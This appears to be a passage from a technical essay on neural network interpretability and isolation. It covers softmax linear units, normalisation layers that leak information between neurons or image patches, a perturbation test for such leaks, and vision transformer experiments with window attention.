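Softmax linear units were a deliberate attempt to make language models more legible. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, wanted fewer neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts. They replaced the usual nonlinear function in part of each layer with one that makes neurons compete:

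SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Here x is the list of values for all the neurons in that part of the layer. Softmax gives most of the weight to the strongest neurons, so the values (4, 1, 4, 1) become about (2, 0, 2, 0). A signal in a single neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, while one spread evenly over four neurons, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its strength. This should make training more likely to give each important concept its own neuron.

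On its own, the change made models perform like ordinary ones that were 30 to 50% smaller. After the researchers added layer normalisation, the models performed about as well as ordinary ones of the same size.

To measure how many neurons were readable, some of the researchers looked at the passages that activated each neuron most strongly, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They had one or two minutes per neuron and counted it as readable if a single explanation covered at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, the share of readable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, it rose only from 33% to 42%.

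The normalisation step that restored performance also weakened the restriction. Suppose four neurons have the values (1, −1, 1, −1), a pattern that no single neuron represents. The competition between neurons shrinks these values to about (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06). Layer normalisation then subtracts their average, 0.19, and divides by their standard deviation, 0.25, which turns them back into (1, −1, 1, −1). The researchers judged neurons by their values before normalisation, but the rest of the network receives the values after it.

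One researcher checked this on a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. Its weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text after normalisation than before. The check was informal and covered about a thousand examples, and the researcher knew which stage each example came from.

Elhage and colleagues still considered the design an improvement, because it let them understand many neurons they hadn't understood before. But they warned that the hidden features might be harder to study than in an ordinary model, and that anyone looking only at the competing neurons could wrongly believe they had seen everything. They later became more pessimistic about their measure of legibility, because it used only the strongest activations, which reveal little about what else a neuron does when it is weakly active.

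Barez and colleagues conclude that when one component is limited, training may still favor packing many concepts into few neurons as strongly as before. They see this as a reason to restrict the whole network, for example by setting most of its weights to zero.

### Averages that connect separate patches

Layer normalisation mixes information between neurons at the same position, while instance normalisation, which BagNet avoids, mixes it between positions. Instance normalisation does this because it replaces each value x with (x − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are that feature's mean and standard deviation over the whole image.

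Suppose an image has four patches, and one feature has the values 6, 2, 2 and 2. The average is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.73, so normalizing changes the first patch's value to (6 − 3)/1.73 = 1.73. If the other three patches had the value 10 instead, the average would be 9, the standard deviation would still be 1.73, and the first patch's value would become −1.73. A next step that sets negative numbers to zero would then erase the evidence in the first patch, even though its pixels are the same. With fixed constants of 3 and 1.73, its value would be 1.73 in both cases.

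The leak can carry more than overall brightness, because each feature passes on two numbers about the whole image. A layer with 64 features therefore gives every patch access to 128 such numbers.

Buglakova, Archit and colleagues (2025), in *Tiling artifacts and trade-offs of feature normalization*, found this problem in three-dimensional microscope images. These images are too large to process at once, so a program cuts them into overlapping tiles and joins the results. The receptive field of their convolutional network covered only part of a tile, so a point far enough from the edges of two overlapping tiles should get the same prediction from both. With instance normalisation, the two predictions differed however large the overlap was. When the network instead normalised with constants saved from training, they matched exactly.

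Closing the leak can reduce accuracy if the network works differently in training and in use. Batch normalisation calculates its averages from the current examples during training and switches to saved ones afterwards. On images of tumour tissue, that switch lowered a network's score for outlining cells from 0.75 to 0.49, where 1 is a perfect match. Batch renormalisation, a variant that uses saved averages during training as well, scored 0.73 without any mismatch between tiles, so in this case isolation lowered the score by only 0.02.

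### Changing everything outside the permitted region

A claim that an output depends only on region P of the input means:

if x and x′ are identical inside P, then f(x) = f(x′)

Here x and x′ are two inputs and f is an output, such as one patch's score. Computer security has a similar requirement, called noninterference, that the actions of users with secret access must not change what other users see.

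A designer can test the claim directly:

1. Run the same input twice and record any difference, which shows how much variation comes from rounding or randomness.
2. Keep every pixel inside P and replace everything else at once, using black, random noise, other photographs and extreme brightness.
3. Compare the patch's own score each time, before the model averages it with the others.
4. Treat any difference larger than in the first step as a leak.

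The test should cover image preparation as well as the network. When Buglakova and colleagues rescaled the brightness of each tile separately, predictions in the overlaps disagreed again, even though the network used fixed constants. Their overlap test would miss a rescaling based on the whole image, because both tiles would receive the same adjustment, but replacing everything outside P would reveal it.

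The network also has to run in the same mode as in real use. If batch normalisation is still in training mode, other images processed at the same time can affect the score.

If changing pixels outside P changes the score, there is a leak, but the test can't rule out a leak however many times the score stays the same. To rule one out, someone has to check every operation in the network for a route from outside P. The test can then catch mistakes in that analysis or in the program. The test is more demanding if the designer searches for the outside pixels that would change the score most, instead of choosing them by hand.

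Maps of which pixels influence an output are a weaker check. In Buglakova and colleagues' network, these maps showed the same small area of strong influence with and without instance normalisation. The rest of the tile also had an effect, but it was spread thinly over many pixels.

P has to include everything the design allows the output to depend on. For stacked local attention layers, that is the nominal reach of the whole stack, not just one window. An ordinary vision transformer would fail the test for any P smaller than the image, because its design doesn't isolate parts of the image from each other. For that model, it is more useful to measure how much the output changes than to check whether it changes.

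### Why training used these paths

In each of these cases, the design left a path open and training encouraged the model to use it. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) offer an explanation for image models in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*. The training signal describes the image as a whole, so the model isn't rewarded for making each patch token describe its own patch. Unrestricted attention then lets information about the object spread to the background patches, which are usually the majority.

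To test the second part, they trained small vision transformers with attention limited to small windows. They measured how often the patch token most similar to the global token lay on the object in the picture:

| Layers with window attention | Most similar patch lies on the object | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1% | 72.3% |
| Four | 52.1% | 71.7% |
| All | 59.8% | 63.9% |

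Closing the path made the patch tokens more local, but it also removed connections the model needed for classification. The 8.4-point loss roughly indicates how strongly training favours long-range connections. For softmax linear units, the equivalent figure is the 30 to 50% reduction in effective model size before normalisation was added. Similarly, concept scores leak because the extra information reduces the error in the final label.

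When closing a path hurts a model this much, a designer should expect the model to learn to use any other path that remains, and should test for this after every fix. The test needs to measure the separation directly, because a fix can remove the visible symptom without removing its cause. Shi and colleagues found that a vision transformer with registers no longer had oversized tokens, but the most similar patch lay on the object only 41.5% of the time, compared with 42.7% without registers.
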